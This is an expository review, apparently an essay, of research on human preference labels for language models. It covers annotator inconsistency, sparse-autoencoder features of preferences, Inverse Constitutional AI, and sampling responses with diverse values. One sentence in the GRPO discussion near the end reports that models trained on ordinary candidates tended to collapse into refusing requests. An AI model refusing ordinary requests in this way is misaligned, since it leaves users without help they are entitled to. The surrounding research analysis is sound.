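Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these failures in PRISM, where annotators also score responses on a scale up to 100. They searched for pairs of near-identical material scored by the same annotator, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more. Of 683 candidate pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent.

That percentage is hard to interpret because only 65 of the 136 pairs contain the same response. In the others, the prompt is the same but the response is different, so the annotator may have liked one answer better. In a wider count in the appendix, the rate is 55% under the same similarity threshold. If that count also matches prompts alone, it has the same problem.

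The firmest evidence is 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical but the scores differed by 35 points on average. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. The constructed preferences include a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the same person scored 87 and 54. A reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive.

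The classification rests on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues present this as support for their categories, but they used generic content as one sign of a non-attitude, so the pattern partly results from how they classified the cases. They concede that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that an observer may be unable to distinguish an extreme non-attitude from a very unstable constructed preference. They also selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the results don't show that 57% of PRISM's ratings, or any particular share, are non-attitudes.

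These scores also differ from preference labels. PRISM annotators see several responses at each turn, so a greeting might score 100 beside poor responses and 50 beside better ones. A change in score also needn't change which response an annotator chooses. If the response compared with the answer about Kanye West would have scored 30 both times, the label would have stayed the same.

### Wording and harm in PluriHarms

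The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts that the same annotators had rated, giving 673 comparisons from 100 people. The researchers judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words, yet the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of those comparisons. They judged one prompt to be clearly worse in each of the other four pairs, but annotators rated the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9% of those comparisons.

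The equivalent pairs suggest that such noise sometimes averages out over many annotators, as a common objection holds, but not always. For two questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart, yet the average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3. For two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, 24% gave ratings that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding annotators would not remove that 15-point difference, because the wording shifted ratings in a consistent direction. The reactor prompts are arguably not quite equivalent, since one asks to increase reactivity while ignoring alarms and the other to maximise power output. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and that such judgements are open to dispute.

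They then tested whether inconsistent annotators affect the overall judgment of harm. They divided how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, by how much they varied within random groups of prompts. A ratio near 1 means the themes made no difference to that annotator's ratings. Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above the median, and the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65.

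The 13.2 points are the gap in mean ratings between the consistent and inconsistent halves of the annotators, though the abstract describes them as the shift from filtering out the inconsistent half. If both halves rated the same prompts, dropping the inconsistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering changes the majority verdict (harmful or not harmful) for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, they simulate panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels of consistent annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts and panels of inconsistent annotators changed it on 11. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%, and it gives no figure for panels drawn from a random half of the annotators, which would show how many verdicts change just because the panel members do.

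The ratio may favour strict annotators. Someone who rates four prompts about animal cruelty 25, 50, 75 and 100, according to how graphic they are, scores as less consistent than someone who rates all four at 100, because their ratings vary more within the theme. Yet the first person may have thought harder about each prompt. This could explain some of the link between consistency and strictness. Most annotators' ratios were still below 1, so their ratings had more structure than random grouping would produce.

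### How much inconsistency a real preference allows

Ghafouri and colleagues expect annotators to have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and worry mainly about judgements of value. They leave open how common the failures are and whether filtering annotators would produce a better reward model. They answer several objections, including that annotators were just careless. They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and the type of content.

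A more serious objection is that existing models already allow for inconsistency. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of each choice, so the same person can label the same pair differently at different times. If someone prefers A to B with probability 0.75, two of their labels on that pair will disagree 37.5% of the time, even though the preference never changes. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that it can be reasonable to train on a weak preference like this, but they reply that a noise model can't distinguish it from an answer with no preference behind it, or from one that follows the wording of the question. This seems right, but it also means that a changed answer is weak evidence of a missing preference.

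Repeated choices between two options resemble preference labels more closely than scores do. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Their analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone answering by coin toss would do so about 34% of the time over six showings. So these people mostly had stable views to report, even on an unfamiliar moral question.

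Participants changed their answers more often when the two patients were closely matched on the factors that the person seemed to care about, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. But Keswani and colleagues also found other kinds of changes. Some participants came to rely on fewer factors over the sessions, while others seemed to vary at random. A developer might want to follow a considered change of mind and ignore the effects of fatigue, but can't distinguish the two from the choices alone.

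Annotators can also be consistent but interpret the same word differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could give the same answers every time, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that repeating the questions would not reveal the difference. Fitting a separate slope for each annotator would show that the two disagree, but not whether they want different things or have understood the instructions differently.

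### Sincere choices that do not serve the goal

People can also genuinely prefer something that doesn't get them what they want. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024) describes a study of 45 students who learned English vocabulary with a flashcard app. For each word, a language model had written two mnemonics, such as one linking "benevolent" to "benefit". Students who got a word wrong saw one of the two mnemonics and rated it from 1 to 5. Students who got the word right chose which of the two would help them learn better. The app also counted how many attempts students needed to learn a word with each mnemonic.

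The study calls the ratings and choices "expressed" preferences and the learning results "observed" preferences. It uses "expressed" to mean stated by the student, which is not how Movva and colleagues use the word.

| Comparison | Share of mnemonic pairs where both favour the same one | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and ratings | 67.5% | 80 |
| Ratings and learning | 50.7% | 73 |
| Choices and learning | 40.7% | 59 |

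The students' choices agreed with the ratings about two-thirds of the time, so they weren't random. But neither the choices nor the ratings predicted which mnemonic worked better. A student's rating of a mnemonic was also almost uncorrelated with how many attempts that student then needed (−0.06).

The figure of 40.7% does not show that students preferred the worse mnemonic, because with 59 pairs the 95% interval runs from about 28% to 53%, which is compatible with chance. The measure of learning is also noisy. It covers only short-term recall and averages over a handful of students per mnemonic, so even a student who could perfectly predict which mnemonic works better would sometimes have disagreed with it.

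The students' choices are still useful as training data because a mnemonic can be effective but offensive, and a learning score would not show that it is offensive. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* therefore combines the choices, ratings and learning results into one estimate of how effective each mnemonic is, and trains the model on that estimate.

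## A procedure for measuring both from one dataset

Regressing labels on features requires measuring how much more of each feature one response has than the other. Movva and colleagues do this without choosing the features in advance. They train a small network to find differences that recur across response pairs, have a language model name each difference, and then regress the labels on these differences.

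Only the regression uses labels, so a developer can run the first two steps before paying for any. If an important contrast seems to be missing, the developer can still generate the responses differently.

### From two texts to a few numbers

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Movva and colleagues use OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which produces 1,536 numbers for each response. They embed both responses and subtract one list from the other:

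e_Δ = e(rA) − e(rB)

In the pair about building a website, A is the preferred response. Much of what the two embeddings encode about websites cancels, and what remains reflects differences such as B's environmental advice. But none of the 1,536 numbers represents sustainability by itself.

A sparse autoencoder represents this difference with a few features. Its encoder multiplies e_Δ by a matrix to get 32 numbers, called activations, and sets most of them to zero. Its decoder has one learned direction per feature, and rebuilds e_Δ by multiplying each direction by its feature's activation and adding up the results. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the rebuilt difference as close as possible to the original. Because the network can use only a few features for each pair, training favors directions that are useful across many pairs.

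The network keeps an average of four active features per pair across each batch. In a batch of 100 pairs, the network keeps the 400 strongest of 3,200 activations, so one pair may keep seven features and another only one. After training, a learned threshold replaces the batch rule.

Movva and colleagues adapted the sparse autoencoder to response pairs by allowing negative activations, so that the sign shows which response has more of a feature. The website pair, for example, should get a negative activation for sustainability. Sparse autoencoders normally allow only positive activations, so a zero could mean either that neither response has more of the feature or that B has more. In practice, networks with this restriction learned many concepts twice, once for each direction.

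The network is also very small, with only 32 features. Movva and colleagues train a separate one for each dataset, whereas autoencoders that interpret the inner workings of language models may need tens of thousands of features. The training loss also includes the error in reconstructing e_Δ from the first eight features alone, which encourages a mix of broad and narrow features. Prediction may require fewer than 32 features, since *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* applied the same approach to six datasets and found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in the embeddings.

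The published prevalence figures give the share of pairs in which each feature is active. Because of the limit of four active features, an average of four of the 32 are active in each pair, so the average prevalence has to be about 12.5%, however similar or different the responses are. The 31 named features in Community Alignment average 12.6%. Prevalence can rank the features within a dataset, but it doesn't show that exactly 13% of pairs differ in sustainability, or that one dataset is more varied than another.

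### Naming the features

At this stage a feature is only a direction in the embedding space. To name it, Movva and colleagues pick five pairs from the top 5% of its activations and ask GPT-5 what distinguishes response A from response B in all of them. They repeat this with different pairs to get five candidate names. Each name has to describe A, even if B has the striking property, so the lists contain names such as "does not discuss food".

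They then test each name's fidelity. They give a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, the name and 300 held-out pairs in which the feature is active. For each pair, the model outputs +1 if the name applies more to A, −1 if it applies more to B, and 0 if it applies to neither. Fidelity is the correlation between these labels and the activations. For the website pair and the name "emphasizes environmental sustainability", the correct label is −1, which agrees with a negative activation.

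Movva and colleagues keep the candidate with the highest fidelity and drop the feature if the correlation isn't significant after correcting for the number of features. Testing all 32 features takes 48,000 judgements per dataset, all made by a language model.

The test is lenient. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and a name with that fidelity accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the activations. The average fidelity is 0.33. Three-valued answers can't match graded activations perfectly, but many names are clearly loose descriptions. The test also leaves out pairs in which the feature is inactive, so it can't measure how many pairs differ in sustainability without activating the sustainability feature. Movva and colleagues call the names a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of activations.

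Only the last step, the logistic regression that controls for length, uses the labels. The website pair has a label of 1 and a negative sustainability activation, so it lowers the sustainability coefficient. The mean coefficient across annotators in Community Alignment is −0.28 per standard deviation. If the feature is active in 13% of pairs and always equally strong, an active pair is about 2.8 standard deviations from zero. At equal length, the response without sustainability then wins with probability σ(0.28 × 2.8) ≈ 69%, close to the 67% implied by the published win-rate effect of −34 points.

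### How well the features predict choices

We can compare AUCs for each dataset to find where the features predict the winner less well than the reward model does. If we draw one random pair that response A won and one that response B won, the AUC is the probability that the model gives A a higher chance of winning in the first pair than in the second.

Movva and colleagues also tested a regression on all 1,536 embedding differences. They fine-tuned the reward model from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. A version with 8 billion parameters was barely more accurate on Community Alignment (68.7% against 68.6%).

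| Dataset | AUC of the 32 features | AUC of the response embeddings | AUC of the reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

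The embeddings column shows that most of the gap between the reward model and the features appears before the autoencoder is applied. On average, the embeddings score 0.063 below the reward model, and the features score a further 0.031 below the embeddings. On HH-RLHF these differences are 0.142 and 0.060. A longer list of features would therefore be unlikely to close the gap. *SparseRM* (2025), which also builds a reward model from an autoencoder's features, reports limited performance when it uses the sparse activations directly, and attributes this to the small number of nonzero values. In these five datasets, sparsity explains at most about a third of the average gap.

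Factual correctness is one likely source of the rest. Right and wrong answers to the same question may differ by a single word, and Movva and colleagues think text embeddings are unlikely to encode which is right. This is partly why they removed questions with objective answers. The AUCs therefore don't measure how the procedure performs on those questions, where it would probably do worse.

When methods keep such questions, accuracy turns out to matter a lot. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) showed GPT-4o 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena and asked what preferences could explain them. GPT-4o named accuracy in 28.5% of cases. These explanations are guesses and don't prove that the original annotators checked any facts, although human raters who saw the same responses selected the model's suggested reason more than 70%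 of the time. Still, a feature list for technical questions that omits accuracy is probably incomplete.

### What the prompt adds

The features describe only the responses, so they can't directly represent whether a response suits its prompt. Movva and colleagues tested how much this matters by predicting labels from three kinds of embedding. Response embeddings alone gave an average AUC of 0.717. Embedding the prompt and response together gave 0.722, and adding terms for interactions between them gave 0.726. (These averages are higher than the 0.703 in the table, presumably because they also include PKU-SafeRLHF and Tulu 3.)

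Movva and colleagues suggest that the prompt adds so little because responses often repeat its important details, as when an answer begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000". Subtracting one embedding from the other probably contributes too, because it cancels anything the prompt adds equally to both. Interaction terms don't cancel, because they let the value of a response's properties depend on the request.

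On HH-RLHF, the interaction terms raise the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, which closes about a fifth of the gap between the embeddings and the reward model. Ignoring the prompt therefore explains part of the poor result, but most of the gap remains after adding simple interaction terms. A more flexible way of including the prompt might close more of it.

### Checks on the features and their names

Movva and colleagues also tested whether they needed an autoencoder. They replaced it first with the 32 embedding dimensions that varied most, and then with the first 32 principal components, which capture as much of the variation as any 32 linear directions can. They kept the naming and fidelity steps the same.

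| Source of the 32 features | Mean fidelity | Features whose names pass | Passing features that are also distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Embedding dimensions | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The principal components do worst even though they capture the most variation. Each one probably mixes several concepts, because nothing limits how many components describe a given pair. The autoencoder's advantage is that its features are easier to name.

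Some annotators in Community Alignment explained why they chose a response, and the procedure doesn't use these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, Movva and colleagues asked a language model whether the explanation mentioned any of the pair's four active features. The explanation mentioned at least one in 60.4% of pairs, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. One annotator preferred a bike-tour plan because its list format made the route easier to follow, and the strongest feature was about lists. Another liked a restaurant recommendation for its locally sourced ingredients, but the strongest feature was about culturally specific framing, so this didn't count as a match.

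The difference of 27 points is good evidence that the features are related to annotators' reasons. But the 33.3% shows that many feature names are broad enough to match an explanation by chance, and the test ignored whether the annotator liked or disliked the feature. The explanations are also imperfect evidence. In the kidney-allocation study, Keswani and colleagues compared how much participants said each factor mattered with how much it influenced their choices. The two differed most among participants with the most stable answers, probably because they relied on very few factors but said that more mattered.

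Three outside machine-learning researchers rated 47 features that predicted the labels in five datasets. By median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. Movva and colleagues call this a basic "sniff test". It covered only features whose names had already passed the fidelity test.

They also reran the procedure on HH-RLHF with a different embedding model, and again with a different random seed. The examples they print are similar across runs. For instance, one run produced a feature for asking for details instead of giving advice, and the other produced one for asking clarifying questions instead of giving information. However, they matched each feature to its nearest counterpart and printed only five matches for each comparison, so we can't tell how often a feature disappears between runs.

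### Starting from the labels instead

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) works in the opposite direction. It looks for a short list of written principles, called a constitution, that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original labels as possible.

Given a pair and its label, a language model proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies every remaining principle to every pair, and votes for the first response, the second response or "not relevant". Finally, the algorithm discards principles that don't help reproduce the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest by the number of correct votes minus the number of incorrect votes.

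This method uses labels from the start, so the resulting constitution describes only expressed preferences. If annotators ignored a difference between responses, a principle about it would fail the final filter. But the voting step produces some information about measurable preferences. In PRISM, a principle favouring "a definitive stance without nuance" applied to 31.2% of pairs and agreed with the label in 49.1% of them. The responses in those pairs differed in this respect, but the annotators showed almost no preference. A developer who kept the rejected principles would have a partial list of measurable preferences, limited to those the language model had proposed in response to some label.

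Movva and colleagues ran both methods on five datasets and took each method's top ten features from each dataset. With length controlled, 43 of the autoencoder's 50 features significantly predicted the labels, against 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. When they put both sets into the same regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21. Inverse Constitutional AI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where 8 of its features were significant in the joint regression, against 4 of the autoencoder's. This way of counting favours specific features that overlap little, and they accept that it isn't the only way to compare the methods.

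The autoencoder found several specific preferences that Inverse Constitutional AI missed, including LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers over refusals and Community Alignment annotators' dislike of sustainability and luxury recommendations. Inverse Constitutional AI tends to find broader principles, such as answering the question directly and with specifics. Of these broader principles, 21 still predicted the labels alongside the autoencoder's features, so they capture something its top ten features miss. This is possibly because a language model can judge whether a response answers its prompt.

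Movva and colleagues also report that Inverse Constitutional AI missed LMArena users' preference for Markdown formatting, possibly because only ten principles were kept. When Findeis and colleagues tested a larger pool and picked out possible biases by hand, a principle favouring numbered lists agreed with 62.3% of the Chatbot Arena labels it applied to. That is close to the 60% win rate Movva and colleagues found for Markdown formatting at equal length.

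*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir et al., 2026), which shares two authors with Inverse Constitutional AI, critiques that method. It argues that a list of principles isn't yet a decision rule, because the list doesn't specify how to resolve conflicts between principles. With the same principles, a language model judge and a simple majority vote chose the same response in only 73% of comparisons. Rewriting vague principles raised this to 78%.

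Movva and colleagues' regression mostly avoids this problem because it gives each feature an explicit weight. However, Clifford and colleagues also found that language models interpret the same principle differently. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they favoured the same response about 73% of the time, compared with 81% when one model judged twice. This is also a concern for the autoencoder's features. Two models searching a dataset for responses that "emphasize sustainability" may well pick out different ones, even though the features' coefficients come from the activations and don't depend on how anyone reads the names.

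### When a feature is missing from the list

The autoencoder's list is only an estimate of which features differ within pairs. It can leave out a feature that does differ, for several reasons:

- The embeddings may not represent the feature. A response that cites a real article and one that cites an invented article could have almost the same embedding.
- The feature may explain too little of the differences between embeddings to earn one of the 32 places. Rare features can still get in if they are distinctive. PRISM's list includes one about substantive information on Israel and Palestine, which is active in 2% of pairs.
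- The autoencoder may have found the feature without anyone being able to name it. The seven networks have 224 features between them, and 64 of these have no name that passed the fidelity test.
- The analyst may have removed the prompts on which the responses differed, as Movva and colleagues did with objective questions.

Until someone has checked the pairs directly, a feature that isn't on the list is therefore "not detected" rather than "not measurable".

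One way to choose which features to check for is to ask what people might care about. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, have a language model write reasons for choosing each of two options, condense these reasons into a short list of named dimensions, and find a direction for each in the embedding space. This method doesn't need choice labels either. For language model responses, it produced 15 dimensions, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance.

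Those 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between response embeddings, or 14% of what the best 15 directions could have captured. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured this on responses drawn at random from the whole collection, so some of the missing variation may be differences in topic between prompts, which would cancel when comparing two responses to the same prompt. Even so, a list of plausible reasons can miss much of how responses differ, so it is best used alongside the autoencoder, which can find differences that nobody thought to suggest.

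A preference that is not detected may still be measurable. If any of the reward model's large advantage on HH-RLHF comes from a separate property of the responses, such as correctness, then the responses differ in that property and the labels correlate with it. A preference for that property would be both measurable and expressed, even though it was not on the list.

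## Preferences people hold that the responses cannot reveal

Annotators can care about something on which the candidate responses never differ. The labels contain no evidence of such a preference, so researchers can find it only by offering people a choice between responses that do differ in that way.

Zhang and colleagues, who ran a large survey, open with the example of a user who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model that writes the candidate replies almost always makes them secular, a religious annotator can usually only pick the secular reply they like best.

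### What people choose when the responses differ

The survey used two dimensions that the social scientists Inglehart and Welzel found to be the main ways answers to the World Values Survey vary. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and openness to social change. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which prioritize autonomy, tolerance and the environment.

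The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose one of four responses to each. Two responses were at opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default response of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions covered 70% of the prompts.

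Llama also wrote the other three responses. Zhang and colleagues asked it for different perspectives on a value dimension, then selected and labelled three of its responses by hand. The model can therefore write a traditional reply when asked for one.

They scored each secular-rational choice 1, each balanced choice 0.5 and each traditional choice 0, then averaged each person's scores. They did the same for self-expression and survival. In every country the averages clustered around the middle, but a substantial number of people fell in each of the four quadrants. The distributions looked similar across countries, so most of the disagreement was between people in the same country.

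The spread probably exaggerates how much people's lasting values differ, because each person's average is based on few choices. Someone who saw 20 prompts saw about 14 on the two dimensions, or seven on each if they were evenly split. The main analysis drops every choice of the default response, which Americans picked 61% of the time. That leaves a typical American with about three scored choices per dimension. Even if everyone chose at random among the three curated responses, averages over three choices would have a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

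A person may choose a traditional response because they hold traditional values or because it suits that one request. In either case, the dataset can't record that choice if none of the candidate responses is traditional.

The popularity of the default response is a bigger qualification. If people had chosen at random among the four options, 25% would have picked it, but 61% did in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Many people evidently like what the model already writes. When Zhang and colleagues added these choices back, the scores shifted towards self-expression, though a significant share of people in every country still leaned towards survival values.

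### What 21 models offer by default

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, the newest of them from early 2025. They used GPT-4o to compare each response with the balanced response from the survey and label which way it leaned. Its labels matched the researchers' labels on the survey responses 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the dimension.

In English, nearly every model scored as both secular-rational and self-expressive. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less consistently. In Hindi, some scored closer to traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, one small Llama model praised civic engagement and inclusivity in English but stressed in Hindi that Wikipedia is free and saves time.

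Zhang and colleagues' main result is that the models' English responses matched 41% of human preference scores. They calculated this figure by taking the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. It doesn't mean that people would choose the models' responses 41% of the time.

Noise in the human scores could lower the figure. Each model's score averages over all the relevant prompts, while a person's averages over only a handful. Suppose everyone's true score equaled the lowest model score on both dimensions. Chance would put about half of the people's measured scores below the lowest model score on each dimension, so the match would be roughly 25%, even though everyone's true values were within the models' range.

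The coverage figures apply more directly to datasets, because annotators usually choose from at most four candidates. Zhang and colleagues counted how often a set of four responses, sampled from one model at temperature 1, included at least one that expressed a given value. Averaged across models, 15% of sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained a survival-oriented one.

If each response independently has a chance q of being traditional, the chance that a set of four contains one is

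1 − (1 − q)⁴

Coverage of 15% corresponds to a q of about 4%, and coverage of 30% to about 9%. At a q of 4%, a developer would need 23 independent responses per prompt to have a 60% chance of getting at least one traditional response. Only about 8% of random response pairs would differ on this feature, so the labels would measure a preference about it imprecisely.

### Why a higher temperature changes words more than values

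A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and picks each with probability proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ is the temperature. Raising τ makes unlikely tokens more likely. But at most points in a reply, the plausible alternatives are different ways of saying the same thing.

For example, GPT-4o gave four replies at temperature 1 to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" All four began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. None suggested that the user should get back to work.

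Suppose a reply's opening determines which values it expresses, and the model has a 96% chance of a secular opening and a 4% chance of a traditional one. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 would increase the 4% to about 9% if it affected only that choice. But it also affects every later token, making badly fitting words more likely. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports that a temperature of 1.4 made a tuned model's responses more diverse but less fluent. Zhang and colleagues also tried temperatures below 1 and found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values.

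Preference training may be one reason the traditional opening is so rare. RLHF usually penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proves that, with this penalty, the model produces the majority's preferred response at a rate far above the majority's share of the population. In the standard formula, the trained model's probability of a response is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

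If 60% of people prefer a secular reply to a traditional one, the Bradley–Terry scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 0.1 and the original model was equally likely to give either reply, the trained model gives the secular one 98% of the time. If a developer then uses this model to write candidates for a new dataset, only about 7% of sets of four will contain a traditional reply, so the 40% of people who prefer it will rarely be able to choose it.

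### How similar models' responses are in general

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for repetition without choosing any value dimensions. They took 100 open-ended queries from real chatbot users, sampled 50 responses per query from each model, and measured how similar the responses' embeddings were. At temperature 1, the average similarity within a model's 50 responses exceeded 0.8 for 79% of queries. Even at temperature 2 with min-p sampling, which excludes unlikely tokens using a cutoff that depends on the model's confidence, 61% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

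Using several models added less variety than one might expect. The average similarity between responses from two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these figures overstate the problem. Jiang and colleagues use as their reference point the similarity of randomly paired responses from their whole collection, which is between 0.1 and 0.2, but responses to the same prompt are naturally more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. Some excess similarity remained under this stricter comparison.

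Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver", but Schaeffer and colleagues find one dominant comparison and many rarer ones. They also note that time was among the least varied topics they tested.

A long tail is better for a developer than two clusters, because a large enough sample will include some of the rarer responses. With four candidates per prompt, most sets will still not include any. Embedding similarity is also only indirect evidence about values. A religious and a secular message of condolence could share most of their wording and score as very similar, although many people would strongly prefer one to the other.

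### Generating responses that differ on purpose

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response in a set makes similar ones less likely. They prompt one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The model can take its earlier responses into account as it writes later ones. For the message about procrastination, GPT-4o now offered a friendly chat in one response and in another questioned whether chatting was just a further delay.

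Averaged across models, the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented response rose from 30% to 53%.

Negative correlation can't explain all of this increase. It helps most when each response has a 25% chance of being traditional. Four independent responses then include a traditional one 68% of the time, while four that never duplicate each other's values always include one, so negative correlation can multiply coverage by at most 1.46. That would have raised coverage to at most 22% for traditional values and 44% for survival values. The prompt must also have made both kinds of response more common overall.

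### Whether models can learn the missing preferences

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the candidates affect what a model can learn. They built three versions of a dataset from PRISM's first-turn prompts, with 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. The candidates came from Llama-3.3-70B at temperature 1 in the first version, PRISM's original 21 models in the second, and Llama with negatively correlated sampling in the third.

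They replaced the human labels with simulated ones. For each of the four values, GPT-4o chose the candidate that expressed that value most, as an annotator who cared about nothing else would. They then trained two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and had the same judge compare each trained model with its original. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference on average.

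The table gives the results for direct preference optimization.

| Value the labels favoured | One model, temperature 1 (8B / 70B) | PRISM's 21 models (8B / 70B) | Negatively correlated sampling (8B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% / 51% | 53% / 52% | 70% / 64% |
| Traditional | 49% / 50% | 56% / 53% | 81% / 82% |
| Self-expression | 68% / 59% | 63% / 62% | 96% / 87% |
| Survival | 51% / 58% | 62% / 60% | 81% / 85% |

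The other three methods showed a similar pattern. Replacing PRISM's responses with negatively correlated ones raised the average win rate across the four values and both model sizes from 52% to 60% when the prompt included ten preferred responses. The average rose from 55% to 69% for supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the preferred responses alone, and from 56% to 75% for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that used the judge's comparisons as its reward.

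Negatively correlated sampling also helped with secular-rational and self-expression values, even though ordinary sampling already covers these well. This makes sense because Zhang and colleagues broke ties arbitrarily, so when all four candidates were equally secular, the label was random.

Zhang and colleagues write that standard methods "cannot learn" these preferences from PRISM's responses. That is a little too strong, because the three methods that trained the model reached win rates of 60% to 65% for survival values, with standard errors of about one point. PRISM's responses therefore seem to contain a weak contrast on that dimension. Negatively correlated sampling also didn't help in every case. With ten examples in the prompt, the smaller model's win rate for survival values fell from 49% to 43%.

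The GRPO results need careful interpretation because the training settings varied. Models trained on ordinary candidates tended to collapse into refusing requests, so Zhang and colleagues often penalized them more strongly for moving away from the original model. That alone would keep the win rate near 50%. For traditional values, however, they used the same penalty on both kinds of Llama candidates, and negatively correlated sampling still raised the win rate from 51% to 83% for the smaller model and from 62% to 79% for the larger one.

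Using the same judge for labelling and testing allows a clean comparison of the candidates. The judge scored 86% for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival dimension on 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand. Its errors matter less here because the test measures whether a model can learn the judge's preference, whatever that is. But no one checked whether people preferred the trained models. Real annotators care about accuracy and tone as well as values, so their labels would probably produce smaller gains.

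Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the case against ordinary sampling is therefore stronger than the case for this particular remedy. Ordinary sampling misses something important, since it fails on two such broad dimensions. Requesting diverse values succeeded on both, but that doesn't show it would help to measure preferences about humour or level of detail. Zhang and colleagues also tested only one wording of the request in these experiments.

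### PRISM and Community Alignment compared

Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% are not in English. In the first turn, annotators chose among three negatively correlated responses and a default one, and in later turns all four were negatively correlated. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreement about identical responses.

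PRISM took a different approach to diversity, using annotators from 38 countries and responses from 21 models. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that this design assumes diverse users or models will produce diverse preferences or responses.

In the features that Movva and colleagues extracted from the two datasets, PRISM's responses differ mainly in whether and how a model engages with the request. Some give an informative answer where others refuse, some ask a follow-up question, and some mention being an AI. Community Alignment's responses differ more in what they recommend, such as luxury or budget options, and in whether they bring up spirituality or social justice.

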